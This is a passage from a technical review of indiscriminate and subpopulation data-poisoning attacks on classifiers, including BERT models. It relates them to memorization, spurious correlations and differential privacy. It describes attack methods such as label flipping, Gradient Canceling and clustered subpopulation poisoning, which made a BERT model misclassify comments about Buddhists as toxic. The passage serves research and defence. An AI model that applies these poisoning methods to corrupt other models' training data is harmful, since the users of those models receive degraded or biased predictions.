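Memorization is one possible reason that networks lost so little accuracy, but it doesn't explain the lowest figures well. Networks that have demonstrably fitted random wrong labels lose much more. The noise profiles have a slope of about 1, and the networks that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained in 2025 had damage ratios between 0.58 and 0.81 at a noise rate of 18%. With label flipping at 3%, ResNet-18's ratio was only 0.05. If memorizing wrong labels usually does more than ten times as much damage, memorization alone can't account for such a small loss.

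An alternative explanation is that clean data outvoted the poisons. In the nearest-neighbour table, even a three-neighbour vote has a damage ratio of 0.09 at 3% noise and 0.52 at 20%, so a network whose predictions partly follow such a vote could produce both the small loss and the larger ones. However, Mallinar and colleagues found straight noise profiles, which counts against this explanation because a vote would give a curve that starts out nearly flat.

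The label-flipping result may also depend on how the poisons were made. Lu and colleagues start their optimized attacks from copies of training images. If they also used copies for label flipping, identical images would carry different labels, as in the main experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, and no network could fit them all. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the networks fitted the poisons.

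Abundant clean data could also protect a model in another way. Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on two-digit subsets of MNIST of different sizes, always with 3% poison, and found that the attacks became less effective as the training set grew. One of them, the back-gradient attack, had looked strong in its original tests, which used only 1,000 training images. If the damage ratio were constant, the loss would be the same at every size, so something else must change with the amount of data. More clean examples may make the decision boundary harder to shift. But a larger training set also requires more poisoned points to reach 3%, which makes the attacker's optimization harder.

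There is stronger evidence that attacks do little damage because they are poorly optimized. Against the same ResNet-18 and with the same amount of poison, label flipping reduced test accuracy by 0.16 points, MetaPoison by 2.05 and TGDA by 5.54. The network's spare capacity was the same each time, so a small drop in accuracy may be weak evidence about the model.

TGDA's success does not clearly show that the buffer fails, however. The attack alters the images but keeps their correct labels, so the network has no wrong labels to memorize. One generator also produces all the poisons, so they may share features, in which case they would not be isolated.

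Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether better optimization could make poisoning much more damaging or would hit a barrier. They first measured how fragile the networks are to direct edits of their parameters. For the MNIST convolutional network, TGDA's poisons changed the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct edit of only 50%, in a direction chosen to do harm, lowered it by 24.78 points. Very bad parameter settings therefore exist near those of a clean network, and the difficulty is finding training data that produce them.

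Training can settle on a bad set of parameters only if the gradients from clean and poisoned data cancel there. If $g(\mu)$ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data and $g(\nu)$ the average on the poison, with ε poisoned points per clean one, the condition is

$$g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) = 0.$$

In least-squares regression, a single point can exert an unlimited pull, so any positive amount of poison is enough, in line with the breakdown point of $1/n$. Logistic regression is different. Along the direction of the target parameters $w$, no poisoned point can contribute more than about 0.28 towards cancelling the clean gradient. The poison must therefore satisfy

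$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{0.28}$$

whenever the numerator is positive. Below this threshold, no attack can produce those parameters, however clever it is.

For example, suppose a target model assigns a probability of 88% to its prediction on every input and is wrong on 20% of the clean data. The clean gradient along $w$ is then about 0.16 and τ is about 0.58, so the attacker would need about 58 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. But if the target makes the same errors and assigns only 62% to each prediction, the clean gradient along $w$ is negative. An attacker who can use arbitrarily extreme inputs could then reach the target with any amount of poison, however small.

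The threshold thus rules out particular parameter settings, not a particular loss of accuracy. Above the threshold, Lu and colleagues could often reach the target with Gradient Canceling, which searches for points whose gradients satisfy the condition. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier indiscriminate attacks when the targets were well chosen. Neural networks therefore appeared robust in 2022 partly because the attacks of the time were weaker, and perhaps partly because there is a real limit on what a small share of poison can do, and neither explanation involves memorization.

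### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would use isolated label flips on CIFAR-10, with no clean copy of any flipped image in the training set. It would train networks of several widths for long enough that the wide ones fit every flip and the narrow ones cannot. Because wider networks may be more accurate anyway, it would compare the test accuracy of each network with that of the same network trained on clean data. It would also have to report the share of flips that each network fitted alongside its accuracy.

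If memorization protects against poisons, networks that fit more of the flipped labels should lose less test accuracy, and retraining without one flipped image should correct predictions on similar inputs while changing little else. If the protection comes from clean data outweighing the poisons, the drop in accuracy should be small even when a network fails to fit them, and stopping training early should reduce it further. The two explanations differ most for a narrow network that trains to the end without fitting all its poisons, because the memorization explanation predicts that the network's general rule will become less accurate.

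The second stage would repeat this with poisons optimized separately for each width. If poisons designed for one network were reused against another, a badly aimed attack could make the second network look robust. If the loss grows at every width as the optimization improves, that would suggest that weak attacks explain the earlier results. The experimenters would also need to measure how similar the poisons are to each other and set aside those that share features.

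Finally, experiments should vary the amount of clean data, once with a fixed number of poisons and once with poisons as a fixed share of the training set. If the damage ratio is constant, doubling the clean data halves the added test error when the number is fixed and leaves it unchanged when the share is fixed. If the added error falls even at a fixed share, including for attacks that need no optimization, then clean data offer some protection beyond diluting the poisons.

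## Rare examples: why networks memorize outliers, poisoned or not

On standard benchmarks, the most accurate networks fit nearly every training label, although stopping training early usually works better when labels are wrong. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting every label improves accuracy because rare cases make up a large part of real data. If so, networks absorb isolated poisoned points as a side effect of the memorization that makes them accurate on clean data.

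### A model of data with a long tail

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird photographs, for example, show many species from many angles and against many backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others is so rare that a training set holds only one example of each, or none. In the model, all members of a subpopulation have the same label, and a learning algorithm often cannot predict that label until it has an example. The algorithm starts with a prior that lists the frequencies that occur, but it does not know which subpopulation has which frequency.

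If the trained model misclassifies a subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$, it gets a share $\alpha$ of all test inputs wrong. The algorithm can't observe $\alpha$, but it can estimate it from the number of times $\ell$ that the subpopulation appears among the $n$ training examples. The probability of $\ell$ appearances is proportional to $\alpha^\ell(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency:

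$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}.$$

The averages run over the prior, rescaled so that all the frequencies sum to 1. Labels carry no information about frequencies in this model, so each misclassified subpopulation with $\ell$ training examples costs $\tau_\ell$ on average. Adding up these costs gives the bound

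$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \sum_{\ell} \tau_\ell \cdot \mathrm{errn}(A, \ell).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(A)$ is the expected test error of algorithm $A$, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error any algorithm could achieve with the same data and prior. $\mathrm{errn}(A,\ell)$ is the expected number of subpopulations that appear $\ell$ times and whose training label the model fails to reproduce. Only the case $\ell = 1$ requires memorization, because no other training example supplies the label.

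This version treats each subpopulation as a single input. If a subpopulation contains many different inputs, as in real data, each term also has a factor $\lambda_\ell$ between 0 and 1, called the coupling, which measures how closely predictions across the subpopulation follow the prediction on its training example. The coupling is 1 for the one-neighbour rule when subpopulations are well separated, and Feldman proves that it is close to 1 for certain linear classifiers in high dimension. He expects deep networks to behave similarly but has not proved it.

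When coupling is strong, a network that memorizes one point's label predicts that label across the point's whole subpopulation. An isolated poisoned point then does little damage only because few test inputs belong to that subpopulation. In the earlier examples, the memorized label affects only a tiny region around the point, which limits the damage even where test inputs are dense.

### What it costs to ignore examples seen once

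A small example, using a prior from Feldman's paper, shows where the benefit of memorization comes from. In this example, there are 1,000 training examples and two classes, and each subpopulation's label is as unpredictable as a coin flip. Half of all inputs come from 500 "atypical" subpopulations, and half from 500,000 "outlier" subpopulations.

| Type | Frequency of each subpopulation | Expected number seen exactly once | Share of test inputs these cover |
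|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Outlier | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The training set contains about 684 examples that are each the only one from their subpopulation, and these subpopulations have an average frequency $\tau_1$ of 0.00027. An algorithm that guesses on all of these subpopulations gets half wrong and loses 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all of this loss comes from the 184 atypical examples. If the algorithm had the true frequencies, it could ignore the 500 outliers and lose only 0.025 points. But a single example from an atypical subpopulation looks like a single example from an outlier subpopulation, so the algorithm has to memorize both to benefit from the atypical ones.

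The argument depends on having enough subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$. Feldman shows that without them, ignoring examples seen once adds almost no error, however many such examples there are. A Zipf distribution, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, has plenty of these subpopulations. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With two classes, guessing the labels for all subpopulations seen once adds about 4 percentage points to an unavoidable error of 8.5%.

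### A wrong label that looks like a rare example

Feldman extends the bound to data with label noise. Not fitting an example seen once then raises the expected error by $\tau_1$ times a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if that difference is negative. Fitting the label is therefore best as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label.

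An attacker who controls a few percent of the data doesn't change this policy. In the Zipf example, suppose the attacker flips 1,500 labels (3% of the training set), all on examples that are the only one of their kind. There are about 8,500 such examples, and 7,000 of them (82%) still have the right label. If the model fits all 8,500 and each label spreads through its subpopulation, the flips cause errors on about 1,500 × 0.47/50,000 = 1.4% of test inputs. Guessing on all 8,500 would cause errors on 4%. Guessing becomes the better policy only if the attacker flips more than half of them.

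The damage ratio is 0.47 in this example, so the poisons do some harm, but not memorizing would do almost three times as much. A lone mislabeled point and a lone valid example of a rare type can be indistinguishable during training, so a training procedure that does well on the tail will fit both.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a wrong label on an ordinary example. If the training set has many similar examples with correct labels, the network can infer the right label from them, and Feldman notes that memorizing the wrong one may do harm. He suggests that benchmark data sets have few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, and that practitioners have therefore tuned their algorithms to memorize aggressively. An attacker could exploit this by mislabeling ordinary examples. The flipped cats and most of the random flips in the earlier experiments were probably ordinary examples, which helps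 explain why memorizing their wrong labels lowered accuracy.

### Estimating memorization with thousands of models

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real data. Computing the memorization score directly requires retraining many times without each example, or millions of runs for a data set of 50,000. They instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the training set. Out of 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any given example and about 1,200 are not. The estimated score is the share of the first group that predicts the example's label minus the share of the second group that does.

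The same models also give the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $h$ is a randomly chosen model from the collection and $y'_j$ is the correct label of the test input $x'_j$. By their error bound, the standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models.

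On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorization score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

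Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a training image with a score of at least 0.25 raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
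| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the training images in these pairs likewise affect only one test image. An influence of 0.2 on one of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images is equivalent to changing the prediction on one test input in 50,000. One image is the same fraction of the training set, which has 50,000 images.

A follow-up test on CIFAR-100 gives direct evidence that such effects are mostly confined to a small share of test images. Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images that appear in the high-influence pairs, at most 1,015 of them, and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs, out of 10,000 in the test set, fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost.

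Some of the strongest effects are artifacts of how the data sets were collected. Influences above 0.4 almost always involve near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and these mostly involve images that look alike but are not from the same series.

The search for pairs also counted only positive influences, whereas a poison should have a negative one. For example, a cat photograph labeled "dog" would make the network more likely to misclassify similar cats. It is reasonable to guess that the damage from a poison is as local as the benefit from a rare example, but these figures don't establish it.

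### Useful exceptions and useless ones

Both correctly labeled and mislabeled examples can have high memorization scores. Feldman and Zhang inspected high-scoring images and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. The influence estimate is more informative, since a valid rare example should improve predictions on similar test images and a mislabeled one should worsen them or have no effect.

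To use influence as a test for poison, however, a defender needs correctly labeled test images of the same rare kind and enough computing power to train thousands of models. Even then, most cases would remain undecided. On CIFAR-100, at least 17,000 of the 18,099 memorized images had no influence of 0.15 or more on any test image of their class. These images could be valid examples with no similar images in the test set, or they could be junk.

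Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation because it trained only the last layer on top of a fixed network. It found only 38 memorized images. Most memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, which gave each memorized image a representation close to those of other images with the same label. If the same happens to a cat mislabeled as a dog, the network represents it much like a dog, and the damage depends on how many other cats it represents that way.

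### Minority groups that the network stores but does not learn from

Memorizing a rare example helps with similar ones in the cases above, but research on spurious correlations describes cases where it does not. Spurious correlations are patterns that hold in most of the training data but have no causal link to the label. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used two data sets with small minority groups. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a waterbird on land belongs to a minority. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, blond men are the smallest group.

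Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes, giving each group equal total weight in the loss. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set, while networks large enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fit every training example. When they left out the extra weight for small groups, worst-group error was high at every size, so model size isn't the only cause.

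Their explanation is that training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorize. Suppose that in 3,000 training photographs, a rule based on the background gets 300 wrong, while a rule based on the bird, which is harder to recognize, gets 480 (16%) wrong. The network then learns the background rule and memorizes the 300 exceptions. If the background rule got 600 wrong, the bird rule would leave fewer to memorize.

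Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier whose inputs include many noise coordinates. As in the earlier example with a million coordinates, the classifier can fit any training point using that point's own noise, without changing its predictions on the others. Each memorized point adds to the squared length of the weight vector, and training selects the shortest vector that fits the data. The squared length needed grows only with the number of minority points $n_{\min}$ if the classifier uses the background, but with the size of the whole training set $n$ if it uses the bird. When the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the background is a much cleaner signal than the bird, a sufficiently overparameterized classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

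These results support the idea that memorization is local, and they also show its drawback. The network fits a waterbird on land but learns almost nothing from it about other waterbirds on land. This would be ideal if an attacker had mislabeled the bird, but the label is correct, so the network fails on a whole group of birds. In Feldman's terms, the coupling is close to zero here, whereas it was substantial for the CIFAR-100 pairs. A poisoned example is harmless to the rest of its subpopulation only when the coupling is low, but then a correctly labeled rare example doesn't help the subpopulation either.

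Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, traced the failure to the loss function. In their linear model, if inputs have no features unique to each example, the classifier first learns the background rule and then has to correct it, because the minority examples still produce errors. With such features, the classifier memorizes the minority and the training loss falls to zero, leaving no error from which to learn about the bird. It then classifies nearly every new input by its background. In the analysis by George and colleagues, flipped points likewise stopped affecting training once the network had fitted them.

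The same paper reports higher estimated memorization scores for minority groups than for majority groups on Waterbirds. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where a ResNet-50 stores its minority examples. Zeroing the two or three channels with the largest gradients changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points on minority groups but by at most 2.15 points on majority groups. This suggests that a few parts of the network handle minority examples. The evidence is limited, however, because the network classified only 47.8% and 69.6% of its two minority training groups correctly, so it had not memorized many of those examples.

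The preference for fewer exceptions also suggests a limit to the buffer. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples until all groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group too. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the training data reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Exceptions can thus change a rule when they are numerous relative to the examples that follow it, and attacks on whole subpopulations rely on this.

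### The price of suppressing memorization

Limiting the effect of every training example also limits the effect of a poisoned one. Differential privacy guarantees such a limit mathematically, and was originally meant to protect the people whose data is used to train a model. In the version that Feldman analyses, changing one training label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A lower $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

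The guarantee applies equally to poisoned and rare examples. Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, and the rest of the training set gives no information about one example's label. Ignoring $\delta$, the model can predict that label with a probability of at most $0.1\,e^\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = \ln 6$ this limit is 60%, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 10%, the same as guessing.

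Feldman calculated how much accuracy a learner loses, with ten classes and Zipf frequencies, when no example may have a memorization score above 0.5. The loss is the same as under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \ln 6$.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
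| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows describe two groups of people in one training set of 60,000, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy for the same protection. Feldman cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov in which differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well-represented groups. He also quotes results from 2017 in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. Training methods may have improved since then, but his bound implies that part of the gap is unavoidable on long-tailed data.

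The protection against poisoning also weakens quickly as poisons accumulate. If an attacker changes $k$ labels, the limit on how much any prediction can change rises from a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = \ln 6$, three poisons raise the limit to a factor of 216, which is too loose to be useful. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a hundred poisons could change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but the model could then memorize almost no rare examples.

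The dropout experiments by Arpit and colleagues seem to contradict this trade-off, since dropout reduced the fitting of random labels with almost no loss of accuracy. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularized networks in that study still fitted their true labels almost perfectly, so they had not stopped memorizing. Only two techniques left training accuracy noticeably below 100%, at around 97%, and with those two, a weaker ability to fit random labels came with lower test accuracy.

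A cruder approach is to filter out examples that have a high loss or that a model trained without them gets wrong. Such a filter would catch many isolated poisons, but it would also discard valid examples from the tail. Removing every ImageNet image with a memorization score of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which gives an idea of the accuracy lost by filtering clean data.

Methods that help minority groups often give difficult examples more weight. Bayat and colleagues adjust the loss so that an example counts for more when a model trained without it predicts a label other than the one given. This raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, without information about which group each image belonged to. But a model trained without a mislabeled example also tends to predict a different label from the one given, so an attacker's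 mislabeled poisons would get extra weight too.

### Telling wrong labels from rare ones

Better methods may partly separate the two kinds of difficult example, because difficulty has several causes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) showed that standard difficulty scores on Waterbirds depend heavily on the background, so an ordinary bird in an unusual place can score as harder than an unusual bird in a typical setting.

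Their method scores each image on how hard its background is and how hard its bird is. It first trains a model that puts more and more weight on the easiest examples, so it learns the background. It then trains a second model on top of the first one's predictions, which pushes it to learn what the background doesn't explain, mainly the bird. The scores are the losses that the image accumulates in the two stages. A standard network trained on the 10% of images the method selected had a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than before.

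Two scores can distinguish an unusual background from an unusual bird, but they can't show whether a label is wrong. An ordinary waterbird on water mislabeled "landbird" would probably score as hard on both, and so would a correctly labeled bird of a rare species in an unusual place. Fazla and Hashemi designed the method for spurious correlations, and their analysis assumes correct labels.

For some poisons, the network's predictions early in training are a better clue. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the network at first predicted the true class of many mislabeled photographs. A confident early prediction that contradicts the label is therefore a reason to suspect the label, as long as the training set has enough similar examples with correct labels. This should work much less well for the only example of its kind, because the early prediction is then little better than a guess.

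Feldman's argument that the two can't be told apart applies to an algorithm that has only the training set and a prior. Outside information can distinguish them. A person who looks at the photograph may recognize a rare species, and another model may have been trained on a thousand trusted examples of it. Checking every example this way takes a lot of work, but a defender would need to check only those the network memorizes, which on CIFAR-100 would still be about 18,000 photographs.

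## Poisons clustered in one subpopulation

An attacker can defeat the buffer within one subpopulation by adding enough mislabeled points to outnumber the correctly labeled ones. A flexible model that fits its training data will then misclassify the group.

### Sixty poisons, together and apart

Suppose a training set has 1,000 subpopulations of 50 correctly labeled examples each, and test inputs come from each subpopulation equally often. An attacker adds 60 poisoned points to these 50,000 examples. The attacker can put all 60 in one subpopulation, where they outnumber the clean examples, or one in each of 60 subpopulations.

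The table compares two rules. The majority rule gives every member of a subpopulation the most common label in it. The one-neighbour rule here amounts to picking one of the subpopulation's labels at random.

| Placement of the 60 poisons | Rule | Error in each poisoned subpopulation | Accuracy lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one subpopulation | Majority | 100% | 0.10 points |
| All in one subpopulation | One neighbour | 55% | 0.05 points |
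| One in each of 60 subpopulations | Majority | 0% | None |
| One in each of 60 subpopulations | One neighbour | 2% | 0.12 points |

Clustering poisons defeats the buffer in the chosen subpopulation but is an inefficient way to lower average accuracy. The overall loss in accuracy cannot exceed that subpopulation's share of the test inputs. Under the one-neighbour rule, scattered poisons cause about twice as many errors in total, because clustered poisons often affect the same inputs. Under the majority rule, an attacker would have to add more than 50,000 points to ruin all 1,000 subpopulations.

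A network with spare capacity could learn the correct rule for the group and memorize the 60 poisons as exceptions, or learn the attacker's label as the rule and memorize the 50 clean examples. If training favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorize, as Sagawa and colleagues argued, the network learns the attacker's rule.

The model must also be flexible enough to treat the group separately. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows this with clusters of points on a plane. When two thirds of the labels in one cluster were flipped, the boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved, because correctly labeled clusters nearby held it in place. A two-layer network with 300 units bent its boundary to fit the poisoned cluster.

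### A limit for learners that decide locally

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that some learners cannot resist such an attack. They call a learner locally dependent if its prediction for a subpopulation depends only on the training labels within that subpopulation. The theorem covers two-class problems and learners that minimize the number of training errors. For any $n$ training examples drawn from $k$ subpopulations, there is an attack of at most

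$$\frac{n}{k}$$

points after which every such learner returns its original classifier with a probability below one half.

The proof starts with the smallest subpopulation, which has at most the average of $n/k$ examples. The attacker adds a copy of each of its examples with the opposite label. Every input in the group now appears equally often with both labels, so the data doesn't show which label is the original. The attacker needs one more point to guarantee that the wrong label has a majority. In the example with 1,000 subpopulations, that makes 51 points.

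The attack can require far fewer points if the subpopulations differ in size. If the smallest makes up a share $w$ of the distribution, fewer than $2wn$ points suffice with high probability. With 1,000 examples, five subpopulations and a smallest share of 1%, this bound is 20 points, while $n/k$ is 200. Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to any subpopulation, provided that the attacker flips more than half of its labels.

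According to Feldman's mixture-model analysis, nearest-neighbour rules, mixture models and some overparameterized linear models meet the local-dependence assumption. Certain wide, shallow networks trained with early stopping also meet it, as long as the label noise is not too heavy. For deep networks, local dependence remains a conjecture. Early stopping was the better choice against scattered wrong labels, but it offers no protection in a subpopulation where most labels are wrong, because the network then learns the wrong pattern first.

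The theorem concerns defences that use only the training data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully annotated validation set could reveal an attack if it includes enough examples from the affected subpopulation. This approach requires the defender to know which subpopulations to check.

### Attacks on photographs and film reviews

In their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot see the training set but has other data from the same source. The attacker trains a similar network, sorts the data into 100 clusters by the network's internal representation, and picks one cluster. The attacker then adds members of that cluster to the training set, all with the same wrong label. The strength of the attack, α, is the number of poisoned points per clean example in the cluster.

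In a training set of 25,000 photographs, 126 poisoned points (about 0.5%) caused a classification error of 74% on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation. The table gives the average loss for the five worst-hit clusters when α was 1. The UTKFace task is to classify photographs of faces by gender, and the IMDB task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. VGG-16 is a large image network, and BERT is a language model.

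| Data | Model | Points lost in the attacked cluster | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, only last layer trained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers trained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | BERT, last block and classifier trained | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | BERT, all blocks trained | 12.9 | 0.5 |

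These are the worst cases, and measuring the damage on small clusters somewhat exaggerates them. Still, in all three pairs, the model with more trainable capacity lost more accuracy in the attacked clusters. On UTKFace, training only the last layer adjusts about 8,000 parameters, compared with 134 million for the whole network.

The smaller accuracy losses outside the targeted cluster affect far more inputs. The five worst-hit clusters for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 averaged about 180 training photographs, or 0.7% of the data. A 61.6-point drop on a cluster of that size lowers overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, while a 1.3-point drop on all other inputs lowers it by about 1.3. If the drop elsewhere is not just variation between training runs, most of the new errors fell outside the group that the attacker chose.

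The damage did not jump when wrong labels reached a majority. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 29.4 points of accuracy when 33% of their labels were wrong (α = 0.5), 61.6 points at 50% (α = 1) and 62.7 points at 67% (α = 2). These losses fit the one-neighbour rule at least as well as the majority rule. They resemble the result of the cat experiment, in which the network reproduced the share of flipped labels. No cluster dropped to zero accuracy, even with two poisons for every clean example.

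The attack worked best when the clusters matched the network's own grouping of images. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 18.7 points when clusters were based on raw pixels and 32.7 when they were based on the last layer. When the attacker targeted VGG-16 using clusters formed with a different network, ResNet-50, the loss at α = 1 fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. Poisons therefore have to be close together in the model's learned representation, which an attacker who doesn't know the model can only approximate.

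In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a more recent paper, Dahme (2026) reports severe damage from mislabeling well under half of a subpopulation. Dahme trained a small network to recognize vehicles from sound recordings, 84% of which were of cars. Relabeling 48 of about 182 truck recordings (26%) as cars reportedly made the network classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars. This may be because the many genuine car recordings reinforced the wrong labels.

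The result is weak evidence, however. It comes from one small network with three training runs per setting, and the strongest attack supposedly flipped the labels of 192 trucks, more than the training set contained. Overall accuracy also stayed at 87.6%, although misclassifying nearly all trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points, unless the clean network had already misclassified most trucks as something other than cars or accuracy on other classes had improved.

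### Larger models and larger losses

Gupta and colleagues tested the role of model size more systematically, with 1,626 poisoning runs on three data sets. In Adult, the model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. In CivilComments, it classifies internet comments as toxic or not, and in CelebA, it classifies photographs of celebrities by gender. The groups came from human annotations, such as a person's education or the religion a comment mentions.

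The attack flips existing labels instead of adding points. The strength α is the ratio of flipped to unflipped labels in the group, so the attacker flips a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the group's labels, which is half at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 2. Target damage is the resulting drop in accuracy on new members of the group.

| Data | Models compared | Extra damage to the largest model, α = 1 | Extra damage to the largest model, α = 2 |
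|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression and small networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four BERT models | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

The percentages are the increase in average damage from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models usually start with higher accuracy and so have more accuracy to lose, but that does not explain the whole difference. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate in absolute terms than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 CivilComments groups.

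The clearest case is a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, about 0.12% of the training set. Poisoning this group reduced accuracy on it by 2% for BERT Tiny and 82% for BERT Medium. At α = 2, the attacker flips about 209 of these labels. Annotators labeled another 40 training comments about Buddhists toxic, so the attack changes the balance from 314 non-toxic and 40 toxic to 105 non-toxic and 249 toxic. A model that treats comments about Buddhists as a separate kind will tend to classify them as toxic. BERT Tiny probably relied on more general signs of toxicity, which the attack did not change.

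The extra capacity hurt the model when the poisons were clustered in one subpopulation. A network that can fit one poisoned point as an exception to the general pattern can also fit an entire group that way, so an attacker who controls the group's labels determines what the model predicts for it.

Model size mattered much less for large groups. At α = 2, the damage to the largest groups differed between models by only 2% on CivilComments and 1% on CelebA. The largest CivilComments group has 31,282 comments, 12% of the training set, so poisoning two thirds of it changes 8% of all labels. That is enough to change even a small model's predictions. Model size mattered most for groups of intermediate size, which have enough data to change a large model's predictions but not a small model's.

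Size is not the only factor, though. On a group of 3,111 toxic comments that mention Black people, damage differed between models by at most 22 points, compared with 80 points for the group of 314. The average damage also depended on the data set. In groups that made up about 3% of the training set, the largest models lost up to 80% on Adult, around 35% on CivilComments and around 25% on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the data sets differ because the Adult records include the features that define each group, whereas a CelebA model has to infer them from a photograph.

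### Groups too small to poison

The attack did little damage to the smallest groups. The damage averaged 4% on CivilComments and 9% on CelebA, and it stayed low at higher values of α. Most of these groups' training examples had wrong labels, yet the models still classified new members much as before.

This partly supports the buffer. A few dozen mislabeled examples remained but had little effect on similar inputs, even though they shared a theme and a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not generalize the wrong labels to the rest of the group, which is what the buffer requires. But they did not establish that the models had memorized the flipped labels. The larger body of correctly labeled data may have outweighed them, and a group that a clean model already misclassifies has little accuracy to lose.

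How the groups are defined also matters. An annotator may group together 40 toxic comments about Buddhists that the network represents as unrelated, in which case each poison is close to isolated. When Jagielski and colleagues formed groups from the network's own representation, 29 poisoned points were enough to raise the error on one UTKFace cluster by 50 percentage points. That training set had only 7,000 photographs, so 29 points had more influence there, but the result shows that keeping the number of poisons small does not by itself protect a model.

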